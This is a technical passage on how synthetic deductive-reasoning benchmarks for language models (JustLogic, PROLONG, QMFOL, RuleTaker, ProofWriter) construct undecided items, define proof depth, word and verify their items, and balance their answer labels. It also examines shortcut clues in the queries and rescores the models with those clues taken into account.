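For an Uncertain item, JustLogic's program takes the statement to be judged from GenericsKB-Best, a collection of about a million simple factual sentences. It picks a sentence that shares a topic word with the argument's conclusion but doesn't already appear in the argument. The label is then certain without any search, because the premises don't mention the statement, and any assignment that satisfies them does so whether the statement is true or false. But the item requires no deduction. A reader only has to notice that the statement is missing from the premises, a shortcut that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

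The undecided queries in PROLONG are almost provable. For each program, the generator described in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* first creates a query and all the facts needed to prove it. It then copies those facts for different objects and alters one of them so that the matching query fails. Suppose that employees may open the payroll system if they have had security training and have a confirmed identity. The program might contain both facts for Alice, but only the training record for Bob, because the matching identity record belongs to Carol. It is then provable that Alice may open the system, but not that Bob may. The same rules apply to both queries, so a model has to check the conditions to tell them apart.

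PROLONG has only two answers, provable and unprovable. Its programs contain no negation, so they can't disprove a query. On an open-world test, every unprovable query would be Uncertain and none would be False.

QMFOL's first strategy uses premises that narrow down the possibilities without settling the query. In the table's third row, the premises prove that the neighbor or the landlord calls, but not which one. A model that overlooks the "or" will answer True. Adding one premise, "The landlord does not call," would make True the correct answer.

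The second strategy gives the result of a chain of rules and asks whether its starting condition is true. A model that answers True infers p from p → q and q, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The item tests whether a model avoids this fallacy, but it may need little search because no rule leads to the starting condition. The model only has to check that the premises neither state that condition nor rule it out.

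Half of RuleTaker's unproven queries are conclusions of rules whose conditions fail, such as "Bob is kind". These are harder because a model must check the rule's conditions, and they account for most of the circuit-rule failures that Clark and colleagues found. The rest are easier queries about facts that no rule could yield, such as "Dave is round".

*Reasoning Core* (2025), a collection of generated reasoning tasks, produces undecided queries by the same process as the others. For one task, it generates a hypothesis and a set of premises about people in a room, and a theorem prover then decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premises, contradicts them or does neither. This makes undecided queries less likely to look different from the others, but gives the researcher less control over how close they come to having a proof.

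An item whose correct answer is Uncertain can't force a model to make inferences if it is scored alone, because the model can get it right by answering Uncertain by default. Inference becomes necessary when similar-looking items have other answers. PROLONG's pairs meet this condition best, because a model that gives the same answer to both queries about a program gets exactly one right. JustLogic's queries about statements outside the paragraph don't meet it, because its True and False queries always concern a statement from the paragraph.

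QMFOL falls in between, because its undecided queries use the same predicates as the premises, but their grammatical form may reveal that they are undecided. In Zheng and colleagues' formulas, the query in a True item is generally an "if" statement, and the query in a False item joins several statements with "and". Queries made with the first strategy for Unknown items are instead single statements or several statements joined with "or". A model trained on enough examples could learn this pattern. GPT-5.4 without reasoning shows little sign of having learned it, since it scored 11.9% on False items.

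Undecided items also test whether a model avoids using outside knowledge to fill gaps in the premises. One item in QMFOLBench has the false premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and asks whether no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode recalled that Mersenne numbers are one less than a power of two, and therefore odd, and answered True. The argument is valid with that definition, but the premises don't include it, so the right answer is Unknown. Extra facts that are consistent with the premises can change only an Uncertain label, so this mistake mostly affects undecided items.

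### The depth of an item without a proof

The depth of a True or False item is the depth of its proof. An Uncertain item has no proof, so its depth must be defined another way, and the definition chosen affects any graph of accuracy against depth.

RuleTaker measures how far a search for a proof gets, working backward from the query through the rules, before it fails. In the alarm chain, removing C → D stops the search for D at once, and removing B → C stops it after one step. Removing A → B stops it after two steps, and removing the fact A stops it after three. If a rule has several conditions, RuleTaker uses the depth of the shallowest branch that fails, since a single failed condition blocks the rule. If there are several possible proofs, it uses the depth of the one that gets furthest before failing, since every attempt must fail.

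This is a reasonable measure of the work a backward search needs, but a reader could also work forward from the facts. If the fact A is missing, a forward search stops immediately, while a backward search takes three steps. If a simple chain of n rules lacks the i-th one, a forward search reaches the gap in i − 1 steps and a backward search reaches it in n − i. Either search is enough to show that the query has no proof. The two numbers add up to n − 1, so the shorter search takes at most (n − 1)/2 steps, less than half the length of the full proof. The reader can't know in advance which end is closer to the gap, and irrelevant rules can add work in either direction. Even so, an undecided query made by cutting a simple chain may need much less work than the provable query it came from.

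Most of RuleTaker's undecided queries are probably shallow. RuleTaker generates equal numbers of proved and disproved queries at each depth, so the extra questions at the lower depths of its deepest test set must be unproven queries. If nearly all the questions at depth 5 have proofs, about 4,300 of the roughly 8,200 unproven queries fail at depth 0. This explanation is consistent with the score of a model that Clark and colleagues trained only to look up stated facts. The model learned to answer False to any fact that the premises didn't state, and it got 11.2% of the depth-5 questions right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. RuleTaker's accuracy at depth 5 therefore mostly measures performance on queries that have a proof or a disproof.

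Tafjord and colleagues avoid the problem by giving unprovable questions the depth "N/A". Their deepest test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and another 8,000 in the N/A group. Accuracy at each depth then has a clear meaning, but these scores leave out about 40% of the questions. A reader also needs the N/A score to see whether a model handles unprovable questions.

JustLogic assigns an Uncertain item the size of the proof that its paragraph supports, although the query is unrelated to that proof. At size 7, for example, the paragraph contains all the premises of a proof with seven argument forms. For Uncertain items, size therefore indicates how much text the model has to read, and perhaps how much could distract it, but not how many inferences the answer requires.

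This can make the decline in accuracy look smaller than it is. Suppose a model's accuracy on True and False items falls from 90% at size 1 to 60% at size 7, while its accuracy on Uncertain items stays at 95%. With equal numbers of the three answers, overall accuracy falls from about 92% to 72%, a drop of 20 points, although accuracy on the items that depend on the proof falls by 30.

PROLONG gives both queries in a pair the same depth, but the unprovable one takes a conventional solver less work. At depth 22, the solver's record of its steps has a median length of 16,812 for provable queries and 6,183.5 for unprovable ones. The solver has to establish every condition to prove a query, but it can stop as soon as one fails. A shared depth label therefore doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, although these lengths don't directly measure a language model's effort, since the model may search in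 a different order.

The safest approach is to report accuracy on undecided items separately and to use proof depth only for items with a proof or disproof. For undecided items, a researcher could record where the gap is and how far forward and backward searches get before reaching it. QMFOL's depth setting needs the same caution. Proving "the neighbor or the landlord calls" takes the whole chain, but a reader working backward can see after one step that nothing rules out the landlord.

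### The case for two answers

A test with two answers is easier to explain than one with three. In PROLONG, a model must return 1 if the program can prove the query and 0 otherwise. Returning 0 doesn't commit the model to the closed-world claim that an unproven statement is false, and there is no third label to define.

The third label has several names, some of them ambiguous. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes ConTRoL, a dataset based on recruitment exams, whose answers are Correct, Incorrect and Can't Say. "Can't Say" could mean that the premises don't settle the question or that the person answering couldn't work it out. "Uncertain" is also ambiguous because a model might use it to express low confidence in its own reasoning.

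Models may also have learned a looser meaning of Uncertain from other datasets. In natural language inference, a standard task in which a system judges whether one text follows from another, the third label is usually "neutral". An earlier version of the task had only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) discusses how unclear the neutral label can be in practice. SNLI, a widely used dataset for the task, leaves some examples out of its training data because people disagreed so strongly about them.

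A precise prompt can reduce this risk. The prompt in *Reasoning Core* states that the answer is "neutral" when the premises neither entail nor contradict the hypothesis. But even when the label is clear, a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model searched completely or gave up. Binary tests have the same weakness. On PROLONG, models answered "unprovable" more often as the proofs got longer.

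Researchers can also get the three-way result by asking two separate yes-or-no questions, first whether the premises prove the query and then whether they prove its negation. "Yes" then "no" would count as True, "no" then "yes" as False, and two "no" answers as Uncertain. If the premises are consistent, two "yes" answers would expose a kind of error that a single three-way question can't reveal. This method requires a second run for each item, and a model that answers "no" whenever it fails to complete the reasoning would still be right on every Uncertain item.

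## Wording the items and checking their labels

A generator computes each item's label from formulas, but the tested model is given English sentences. If a sentence doesn't mean the same as its formula, a model can reason correctly and still get the item wrong. The subject matter can also interfere, because a model may have learned in training whether the query is true, or may reason less accurately from premises that sound absurd.

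### From formulas to sentences

The simplest method fills fixed templates with words from short lists. For RuleTaker, Clark and colleagues used three templates for rules, so their program can write the same rule as "If someone is young and round then they are kind", "All young round people are kind" or "Young round people are kind". Items about people use ten names and 14 adjectives, while items about animals use ten animals, ten adjectives and six verbs such as "chases" and "likes". ProofWriter's sentences look much the same, and Chen and colleagues count only 101 different words in that dataset.

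With so few templates, a designer can check by hand that each one means the same as its formula. But a model trained on the data may learn to handle those sentence patterns and little else. Clark and colleagues tested this with items that crowdworkers had paraphrased into more natural English. A model trained only on the templates got 66% of these items right, compared with 50% for guessing and 98% for a model also trained on paraphrases.

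JustLogic fills its templates with whole sentences from GenericsKB-Best, the collection of factual sentences that also supplies its Uncertain queries. Each logical form has a list of alternative expressions. For example, "not p" can become "It is a common misconception that p" or "The claim that p does not correspond with reality", and "if p, then q" can become "Provided that p, we know that q". When Chen and colleagues later added "and" to the generator, they wrote twelve expressions for it.

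JustLogic's vocabulary has 10,557 words, more than twice FOLIO's. On a standard readability formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text, JustLogic scores 20.6, FOLIO 18.8 and ProofWriter 1.0. But the formula is based only on the length of words and sentences, so a phrase like "it is a common misconception that" raises the score without making the text much more like human writing.

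Using more expressions also makes it more likely that a sentence's wording won't match its intended logic. One JustLogic premise begins "One may reasonably assume that if", and the generator treats the rest as a plain conditional. Taken literally, the premise means only that the conditional is reasonable to assume, not that it is true. Most readers will understand the intended meaning, but the label is correct only under that reading.

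For QMFOL, Zheng and colleagues have DeepSeek-V3.2, in thinking mode, write the text from a set of formulas and a topic, such as "University". The model first chooses what the formulas are about, for example students. It then gives each predicate a meaning, such as "is enrolled in the capstone course", and finally turns each formula into a sentence. The instructions prescribe openings such as "For every student", which limits how freely the model can word the sentences. They also require that no predicate imply or exclude another.

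Here is how "if P, then not Q" could look in each style. The first and third sentences apply to every person or dish, while JustLogic's version joins two complete statements.

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates (RuleTaker, ProofWriter) | If someone is rough then they are not blue. |
| Templates with real sentences (JustLogic) | Provided that fairways are lawns, it is a common misconception that doors are solids. |
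| Model-written text (QMFOL) | For every dish, if the dish is served hot, then the dish is not sour. |

### Premises that disregard the facts

In a JustLogic sample printed by Chen and colleagues, one premise is that if sound travels through different kinds of matter, then every soul is a candidate for immortality. The other is that the claim about souls is a misconception. It follows by modus tollens that sound does not travel through different kinds of matter. The design allows conclusions like this, which contradict physics, so that a model can't rely on memory instead of the premises.

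To test whether prior knowledge helps, Chen and colleagues withheld the premises and asked GPT-4 to judge the queries using only that knowledge. If it doesn't help, accuracy should fall to chance. They ran the same test on four other benchmarks, including CLUTRR, where the task is to identify how two people in a story are related from 16 possible answers.

The original prompt also told GPT-4 that each answer should appear about equally often. This instruction could hide the effect of knowledge, since a model that recognized most queries as facts might still spread its answers evenly. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the instruction. The table gives GPT-4's scores with the instruction, and their distance from chance, in percentage points, with and without it.

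| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-4's score | Distance from chance | Distance without the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustLogic | 33.3% | 33.7% | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| CLUTRR | 6.3% | 8.3% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| ProofWriter | 33.3% | 37.0% | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| FOLIO | 33.3% | 40.0% | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25.0% | 52.1% | 27.1 | 25.4 |

The main result holds when the prompt is changed. Without the premises, GPT-4 could still answer more of the human-written questions in FOLIO and LogiQA 2.0 than it would by guessing. One FOLIO question is whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. JustLogic's near-perfect 0.4 does not hold, and CLUTRR comes closer to chance without the line.

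A score can be far from chance for reasons other than knowledge. Llama3-70B scored 24.7% on ProofWriter, well below chance, although nobody can know from experience whether "Gary is not red". A preference for one of the answers could produce such a score. On CLUTRR, the same model's score without the line was 9.7 points from chance, further than on FOLIO. First names may be part of the reason, because a name like Lorraine suggests a woman, which makes about half of the family relations unlikely.

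On JustLogic, Llama3-70B scored 39.0% with the original prompt. A likely explanation is that JustLogic's labels are not fully independent of the facts. The generator starts from sentences that are supposed to be true and negates only 30% of its conclusions. The query is therefore factually true in about 70% of True items but only about 30% of False items, where it reverses the conclusion. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have used prior knowledge despite instructions not to, but that can't be right for this test, because the model was instructed to use the knowledge it has.

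The wording of the queries gives clues to the label. A model that answered True to every fact and False to everything else would get about 70% of the True and False items right and all the Uncertain ones wrong, or about 46% overall. GPT-4 scored far lower, which shows that it did not benefit from the queries alone, but its score can't show that the queries contain no clues.

### Whether false-sounding sentences confuse models

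Withholding the premises also does not test whether sentences that contradict facts a model learned in training interfere with its reasoning. If they do, a low score could reflect the conflicting content instead of poor deduction.

Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of five models on items with factually accurate and inaccurate conclusions and found no consistent difference. On single-step proofs, some models did better with inaccurate conclusions. When the comparison included larger proofs, GPT-4o and Llama3-70B did relatively worse on items with inaccurate conclusions, and o1-mini did relatively better. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of a consistent difference to the prompt, which tells models to rely only on the paragraph, and to the worked examples, some of which have answers that contradict the facts.

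This makes it unlikely that false conclusions explain most of the errors, but the comparison is rough. It assumes that every GenericsKB sentence is true, though the collection includes "football is a memory-making machine". The conclusions it counts as inaccurate are therefore the ones containing "not", so it can't separate the effect of falsehood from that of negation. It also leaves out the premises. Almost every JustLogic item links unrelated subjects, whether or not its conclusion is true, so there is no group of ordinary-sounding items to compare with.

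As a second check, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting each next word of a text. If JustLogic's sentences were very unnatural to models, its perplexity should be high. For both models they tried, it was about the same as FOLIO's and lower than that of CLUTRR, ProofWriter and LogiQA 2.0.

However, a model can predict the words of a sentence without understanding it. In JustLogic, a statement in one premise usually appears again in another, and a model can easily predict the repeated words without grasping how the statement bears on the argument. Chen and colleagues themselves found that models made some errors by misreading sentences.

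### Checking the labels

For JustLogic, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the formulas from each item's stored proof and recomputed its label with truth tables. The two labels agreed for 6,972 of the 7,000 items (99.6%). Chen and colleagues do not describe the other 28, but these must be Uncertain items whose queries the premises actually prove or disprove, because the True and False labels must all be right. The same audit found that the premises entail the stated conclusion in every item, and True items ask about that conclusion while False items ask about its negation.

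This should be impossible if Uncertain queries come from outside the argument, but in about 5% of the Uncertain items in the test set, the queried statement appears in the paragraph. The premises usually still leave its truth open, but occasionally they settle it. The 28 items are about 1% of the Uncertain class, and a perfect reasoner would lose only 0.4 points over the whole dataset because of them.

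The audit checks formulas, so it can't detect a problem in the English, such as an "or" that a reader could take as exclusive. In the earlier example of a constructive dilemma, the premises prove that either the museum or the library is shut, and JustLogic would label that query True. If "or" were exclusive, the correct label would be Uncertain, because both could be shut on the same day.

Truth tables also represent each sentence as a separate letter, regardless of its meaning. If the premises establish that dogs are capable of barking and the query is "Dogs can bark", the table contains two unrelated letters and gives Uncertain, although an English speaker would answer True. JustLogic chooses Uncertain queries that share a topic word with the conclusion, which makes such near-duplicates more likely than choosing queries at random would.

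In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) compared English sentences with their formulas in 275 entries from FOLIO, where both were written by hand. They found an incorrect formula in 42.5% of the entries. Some of these formulas had misplaced parentheses or other errors of form, but most were well formed and had a different meaning from the sentence. In addition, 17.8% of the entries had an ambiguous sentence that a careful reader could translate in more than one way.

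They also ran the solver Z3 on FOLIO's original formulas, and its answers disagreed with the dataset's labels 18% of the time. Their manual review found that only 8.4% of the labels were wrong, so many of the disagreements came from faulty formulas. In about 2% of cases, the label depended on background knowledge that the premises didn't state. When a label and a formula disagree, a solver can't determine which one matches the English.

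A generator such as JustLogic's writes the formula first, so no person can mistranslate an English sentence into logic, but the generator can still mistranslate the formula into English. The same review covered 100 entries from MALLS, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote each sentence and its formula together. Its creators had said that people checked these entries, yet 42% of the formulas were wrong.

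Zheng and colleagues try to catch such errors in QMFOL by translating the English back into logic. The same DeepSeek model extracts a new list of predicates from the finished text and writes new formulas. The theorem prover Vampire then decides whether these formulas make the query True, False or Unknown. If the result matches the intended label, the item stays. Otherwise the model rewrites the text, and the program discards the item after too many failures.

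This check takes the English into account, which a truth table built from the original formulas does not. A faulty item can still pass if the translation into English and the translation back contain matching errors. Suppose the formula for a rule means "if a student passes the exam, the student graduates", and the model writes "a student graduates only if the student passes the exam". This reverses the rule, but if the model then misreads "only if" as "if", it recovers the original formula and the item passes. Using one model for both translations makes matching errors more likely.

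Zheng and colleagues recognized this risk and inspected 50 random items by hand, finding no inconsistencies. That is reassuring but doesn't rule out a modest error rate. If 5% of the 2,880 items were faulty, a random sample of 50 would contain no faulty items about 8% of the time.

The round-trip check also compares only the labels, not the formulas, so it is weakest for Unknown items, which are already the hardest to control. If the translation omits a rule that a True item needs, the answer changes to Unknown and the check catches the error. If it omits a rule from an Unknown item, the answer usually stays Unknown, so the item passes even though it has become easier.

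Vampire also cannot check whether the predicates are independent, because it processes only symbols. The Mersenne-number item described earlier broke the writing instructions by including two predicates that exclude each other, "is a multiple of 2" and "is a Mersenne number". DeepSeek still made an error by using the definition of a Mersenne number to answer.

The quality of the items also depends on the model that writes them. Zheng and colleagues chose DeepSeek because GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B often strayed from the assigned meanings in early trials. Models also make mistakes when translating free prose into logic. Even with Brunello and colleagues' corrected formulas, the best of the three models they tested, Gemma 4 31B, translated only 82.7% of FOLIO's unambiguous sentences correctly. QMFOL's rigid sentences are probably easier to translate, but a generator that aimed for more natural writing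 would make the check harder.

### The same logic with different subjects

If a test measures only deduction, changing the subject of an item while keeping its logic should not change the score. Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Disentangling Logic* with a benchmark called ContextHub. Each propositional template appears in an abstract version, with letters for statements, and in versions about specific subjects such as health, religion and mathematics. A language model wrote the versions about specific subjects. The items have four levels of difficulty, with trees two to five layers deep.

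The table compares scores on the abstract version of the deductive items with the lowest and highest scores among nine everyday subjects. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the three labels. For each label, F1 combines the share of that label's items that a model identifies with how often the model is right when it gives that label. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Easiest level, abstract | Easiest level, everyday | Hardest level, abstract | Hardest level, everyday |
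|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.3–90.0 | 45.1 | 44.0–55.2 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 90.9 | 73.8–85.5 | 49.6 | 45.9–51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.0 | 71.9–86.5 | 76.9 | 44.6–54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 67.4–89.5 | 83.5 | 39.8–52.9 |

GPT-4o scored more than 30 points lower on the hardest items when ordinary sentences replaced the letters. The smallest model in the table usually did slightly better with the sentences. Hua and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at abstract logic, while weaker ones rely more on context. The results for GPT-4o and the largest Llama model fit this conclusion, but Qwen1.5 110B did almost no better with letters than with sentences on the hardest items.

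Subject matter alone may not explain the gap. The everyday version also requires a model to find the logical structure in prose, while the abstract version makes it explicit. Some everyday statements are factually doubtful, such as "All of Galois theory was developed by Galois alone", which might lead a model to correct them. Mismatches between the text and its template are a less likely cause. Human reviewers judged that 96.4% of the hardest items they sampled, and all of the sampled items at other levels, kept the original structure. But the errors in MALLS are a reason not to treat human approval as proof.

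QMFOLBench isolates the effect of subject matter better, because all its items use the same kind of sentence. Zheng and colleagues wrote the same logical structures about food, animals, universities and mathematics, with 720 items on each. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode answered 96.7% of the university items correctly, but only 77.9% of the mathematics items. It got 16.8% of the mathematics items wrong despite solving the same structure in all three other subjects. Zheng and colleagues found that in these cases the model tended to use mathematical facts that weren't in the premises.

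Part of that drop may come from the items. Mathematical terms often depend on one another by definition, so independent predicates are harder to find, and the Mersenne item shows that the generator sometimes failed to find them. But this can't be the whole explanation, since other models handled the same items without trouble. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.1% on mathematics, its highest score on any subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.7% on universities and between 77.8% and 79.0% on the other subjects.

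The subject of the items barely changed the scores of the two strongest models. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort stayed between 96.8% and 98.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between 98.8% and 99.9%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so harder items could still reveal one. None of these items is abstract, so the results also don't show whether the gap that Hua and colleagues found between letters and sentences persists in newer models.

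For the weaker models, the subject can affect accuracy as much as a large change in the amount of inference. DeepSeek's accuracy differed by 19 points between universities and mathematics, more than the 13 points it lost between the smallest and largest proofs in the benchmark. A graph of accuracy against depth is therefore reliable only if the mix of subjects is the same at every depth. QMFOLBench ensures this by using the same four topics for each combination of depth and width, while JustLogic relies on choosing sentences at random.

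## Balancing the answers and testing for shortcuts

The mix of correct answers also has to stay the same at every depth. If one answer becomes more common as proofs get deeper, a model that gives that answer too often will score higher without doing any more reasoning, and the graph of accuracy against depth will make the gain look like skill. Even when the answers are balanced, a model can still guess the correct one if it correlates with the wording of the query or the number of premises.

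### Balance at every depth

Suppose a test has 100 items at each of seven depths. Uncertain is the correct answer for 20% of items at depth 1, and its share rises by five points per depth to 50% at depth 7. Over the whole test, 35% of items are Uncertain, so the three answers look almost evenly balanced. But a model that always answers Uncertain scores 20% at depth 1 and 50% at depth 7, so it appears to reason better as the proofs get longer.

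The same drift can hide a real decline in accuracy. For example, a model might get 95% of Uncertain items right at every depth while its accuracy on True and False items falls from 80% to 60%.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering Uncertain, drifting test | 20.0% | 50.0% | +30.0 |
| The model, drifting test | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| The model, one third of each answer at both depths | 85.0% | 71.7% | −13.3 |

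A sound design fixes the number of items for each combination of depth and label. With seven depths, three labels and 50 items per combination, a test has 1,050 items, and giving the same answer every time scores exactly one third at every depth. JustLogic's test set also has 1,050 items, with 150 at each proof size. Chen and colleagues report that 32.8% of its items are True, 32.3% False and 34.9% Uncertain, but these are shares of the whole test, so we can't tell from them whether the mix varies with proof size.

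Filling every combination requires assigning a depth to undecided queries, and the definition of that depth can itself give a clue to the answer. Earlier datasets balanced unprovable queries by how far a backward search gets before it fails. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* points out that forward inference in these items then tends to run out after very few layers, more often than in provable ones. A model could therefore use the amount of forward inference to guess the label without checking whether it reaches the query. The paper instead defines the depth of an unprovable item as the layer at which forward inference produces nothing new, and balances on that. This removes the clue, though the items may now be uneven in how far a backward search gets.

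### How a model scored 11% on a balanced test

RuleTaker's deepest test set has 20,192 questions, half of them true and half false, so guessing would score 50%. Clark and colleagues gave it to a model they had trained only on depth-0 questions, which need no inference. The table's last column is computed from the other two.

| Depth | Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100% | 0 |
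| 1 | 4,434 | 57.9% | about 1,870 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 34.3% | about 1,920 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 20.4% | about 1,910 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 10.2% | about 1,920 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 11.2% | about 1,780 |

The score of 11% is too low to come from guessing, although the overall score of 53.5% is about what guessing would give. Clark and colleagues explain that the model had learned to treat every fact as false unless the premises stated it, because that rule always worked in its training data.

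Suppose a model treats every fact that the premises don't state as false. If the premises prove that Bob is green without stating it, the model wrongly answers False to "Bob is green" and True to "Bob is not green". If nothing proves that Bob is kind, the model correctly answers False to "Bob is kind" and True to "Bob is not kind", because a closed-world test counts anything unproven as false. Its accuracy at each depth is therefore close to the share of queries about facts that have no proof.

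The error counts support this explanation. RuleTaker's generator is designed to produce the same number of provable queries at each depth, and the model made nearly the same number of mistakes at every depth from 1 to 5. But the number of unproven queries fell from about 2,570 at depth 1 to about 220 at depth 5. The accuracy of a model that did the opposite, treating every unstated fact as true, would have risen from about 42% to about 89% over the same range, also without any inference.

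Balancing true and false answers at each depth would not have prevented this, because RuleTaker's generator already pairs each true query with a false one from the same depth and negates half of the unproven queries. The imbalance was between provable and unprovable queries, and the True and False labels don't distinguish them. A closed-world test therefore has to balance provability as well as truth at each depth. In a three-answer test, unprovable queries have their own label, Uncertain, so balancing the labels balances both.

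A model that can apply rules may show the same pattern. The model trained on questions up to depth 1 scored 99.0% at depth 1 but 36.8% at depth 2 and 12.3% at depth 5. It probably stopped after one step and labeled statements that needed more steps false, but without the explanation above, a reader might take the 12.3% as evidence that long proofs confuse the model.

### Checking ProofWriter's balance

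Unknown is the answer to about 40% of the questions in the deepest open-world test set of ProofWriter, although Tafjord and colleagues describe the dataset's answers as "equally divided" among the available labels. The deepest test set has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5, all with a proof or a disproof, and about 8,000 unprovable ones, which must all be Unknown in the open-world version. If True and False split the rest evenly, each has about 30%. In the closed-world version, an unprovable query can be true or false, so an equal division is possible.

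A model that always answers Unknown therefore scores about 40% overall and 0% at every numbered depth. If the answers were "equally divided", it would score about one third overall.

A smaller dataset, *proofwriter deduction balanced*, evens out these totals. Each of its two splits has 300 open-world ProofWriter items, with 100 for each label and 50 for each depth from 0 to 5. However, the labels don't seem to be balanced within each depth. Of the first 35 items listed, 14 are Uncertain (the dataset's name for Unknown), with seven at depth 0, one at depth 1, three at depth 2 and three at depth 3. Ten of these 35 items are at depths 4 and 5, and none of them is Uncertain, which would happen only about 2% of the time if a third of the items at those depths were Uncertain.

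The depth numbers on Uncertain items probably come from RuleTaker's older convention of measuring how far a search gets before it fails, which Tafjord and colleagues dropped from most of their own results. In one depth-0 item, the question is whether the bear visits the cat, and the search fails immediately because no rule has the conclusion that anything visits anything. Searches that fail only after five steps are rare, so a sampler that fills depth 5 will mostly find True and False items. On such a test, a model that answers Uncertain too often will seem to get worse with depth even if its reasoning doesn't change.

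### Clues in JustLogic's queries

JustLogic has nearly equal numbers of True, False and Uncertain answers, but a rule that performs no inference still does well on it. Chen and colleagues found this when they analyzed their own benchmark, and they attribute it to two regularities in how the generator produces queries.

The first shortcut, noted earlier, is that the statement in a True or False query also appears in the paragraph, while the statement in an Uncertain query usually does not. On average, the longest run of words the query shares with the paragraph is 10.4 words for True items, 10.3 for False and 2.5 for Uncertain. A rule that searches the paragraph for matching text and answers Uncertain when the statement is missing separates Uncertain items from the rest with 89.2% accuracy. Using the generator's record of which sentence each symbol stands for, the same rule reaches 98.1%.

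The wording of the query also differs by answer. The generator nearly always puts True and False queries into a template, such as "The claim that fertilizers contain phosphorus holds true". It usually copies Uncertain queries straight from their source, as in "Fertilizers contain phosphorus". Only 37.9% of Uncertain queries have a template, compared with 94.2% of True and 99.1% of False ones. A rule can therefore separate Uncertain items from the rest with 84.6% accuracy without using the paragraph.

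The rules choose between True and False by checking whether the query contains a negation template. This works because the generator negates only 30% of its conclusions, so about 70% of True queries contain no negation and about 70% of False queries do. The rule with access to the symbols correctly labels 71.8% of True items and 71.4% of False items.

| Method | Overall | True | False | Uncertain |
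|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap and negation rule, with the generator's symbols | 79.6% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Overlap and negation rule, text only | 71.8% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 85.3% |
| Template rule, query only | 66.4% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 62.1% |
| Trained word classifier, query only | 63.2% | 57.3% | 65.8% | 66.5% |
| Trained word classifier, paragraph and query | 38.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 42.5% |
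| Always Uncertain | 35.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 79.6% is higher than the headline scores of seven of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested. A model doesn't have the generator's symbols, so 71.8% is the better estimate of what crude text matching can achieve. But a language model can recognize a reworded sentence much better than a text-matching rule can, so it could come close to 79.6%.

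The word classifier trained on the query alone scored 63.2%, but adding the paragraph lowered its score to 38.4%, barely better than always answering Uncertain. The extra words probably made the useful words in the query harder to detect, and a classifier that only weighs individual words can't tell whether a statement in the query also appears in the paragraph. If Chen and colleagues had run only the version with the paragraph, they might have concluded that the test had no shortcuts.

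The same caution applies to other benchmarks that pass such a check. *PetriBench* (2026) tests reasoning about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A predictor that used simple counts, such as the numbers of places, arcs and tokens, stayed within about five points of the trivial baseline on all six tasks and fell below it on two. This is good evidence that those counts don't reveal the answers, but it doesn't rule out a clue in how the parts are connected.

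### Rescoring the models

A test can contain a shortcut that the models don't use, so Chen and colleagues recomputed every model's score separately on the items labeled True or False and on the items that the overlap and negation rule gets wrong. The last column of the table gives an additional estimate, explained below, for the six models tested on every item.

| Model | All items | True and False only | Rule is wrong | Estimate from label mix |
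|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% | 54.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% | 52.1% |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 62.0% | 47.5% | 47.3% | – |
| Qwen 14B (R1 Distill) | 61.7% | 47.9% | 47.3% | – |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8% | 52.4% | 55.1% | 53.8% |
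| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 29.0% | 43.5% | 35.1% |

GPT-5.5 loses 5.6 points on questions where the shortcut rule gives the wrong answer, and Llama3-70B loses 15.5, so the gap between them widens from 24.2 to 34.1 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the shortcut substantially inflates the scores of the weaker models but barely affects the strongest.

The mix of labels also contributes to the drop. The rule gets about 214 of the 1,050 items wrong, and its accuracy on each label implies that only about 20 of these are Uncertain. Every model does best on Uncertain items, so a group with few of them will lower a model's score whether or not the model uses a shortcut. The last column estimates this effect by giving the score a model would get on 194 True and False items and 20 Uncertain ones if it were as accurate on them as on the same kinds of item in the full test.

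The label mix accounts for GPT-4o's entire drop. For Llama3-70B, it accounts for about 12 of the 15.5 points, leaving about 3 unexplained, similar to GPT-5.5. GPT-4o-mini scores higher than the estimate. These results give little sign that the weaker models relied more on the negation clue. DeepSeek R1 has the largest unexplained drop, but its score in that column is based on only about 70 items.

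This comparison also cannot show whether the models use the overlap clue, because only about 20 Uncertain items lack it. GPT-4o seems to answer Uncertain when it fails to find a proof, rather than by following the overlap rule. A model that followed the rule would answer Uncertain for about a third of the items, but GPT-4o does so for 55.3%, including many whose query plainly appears in the paragraph.

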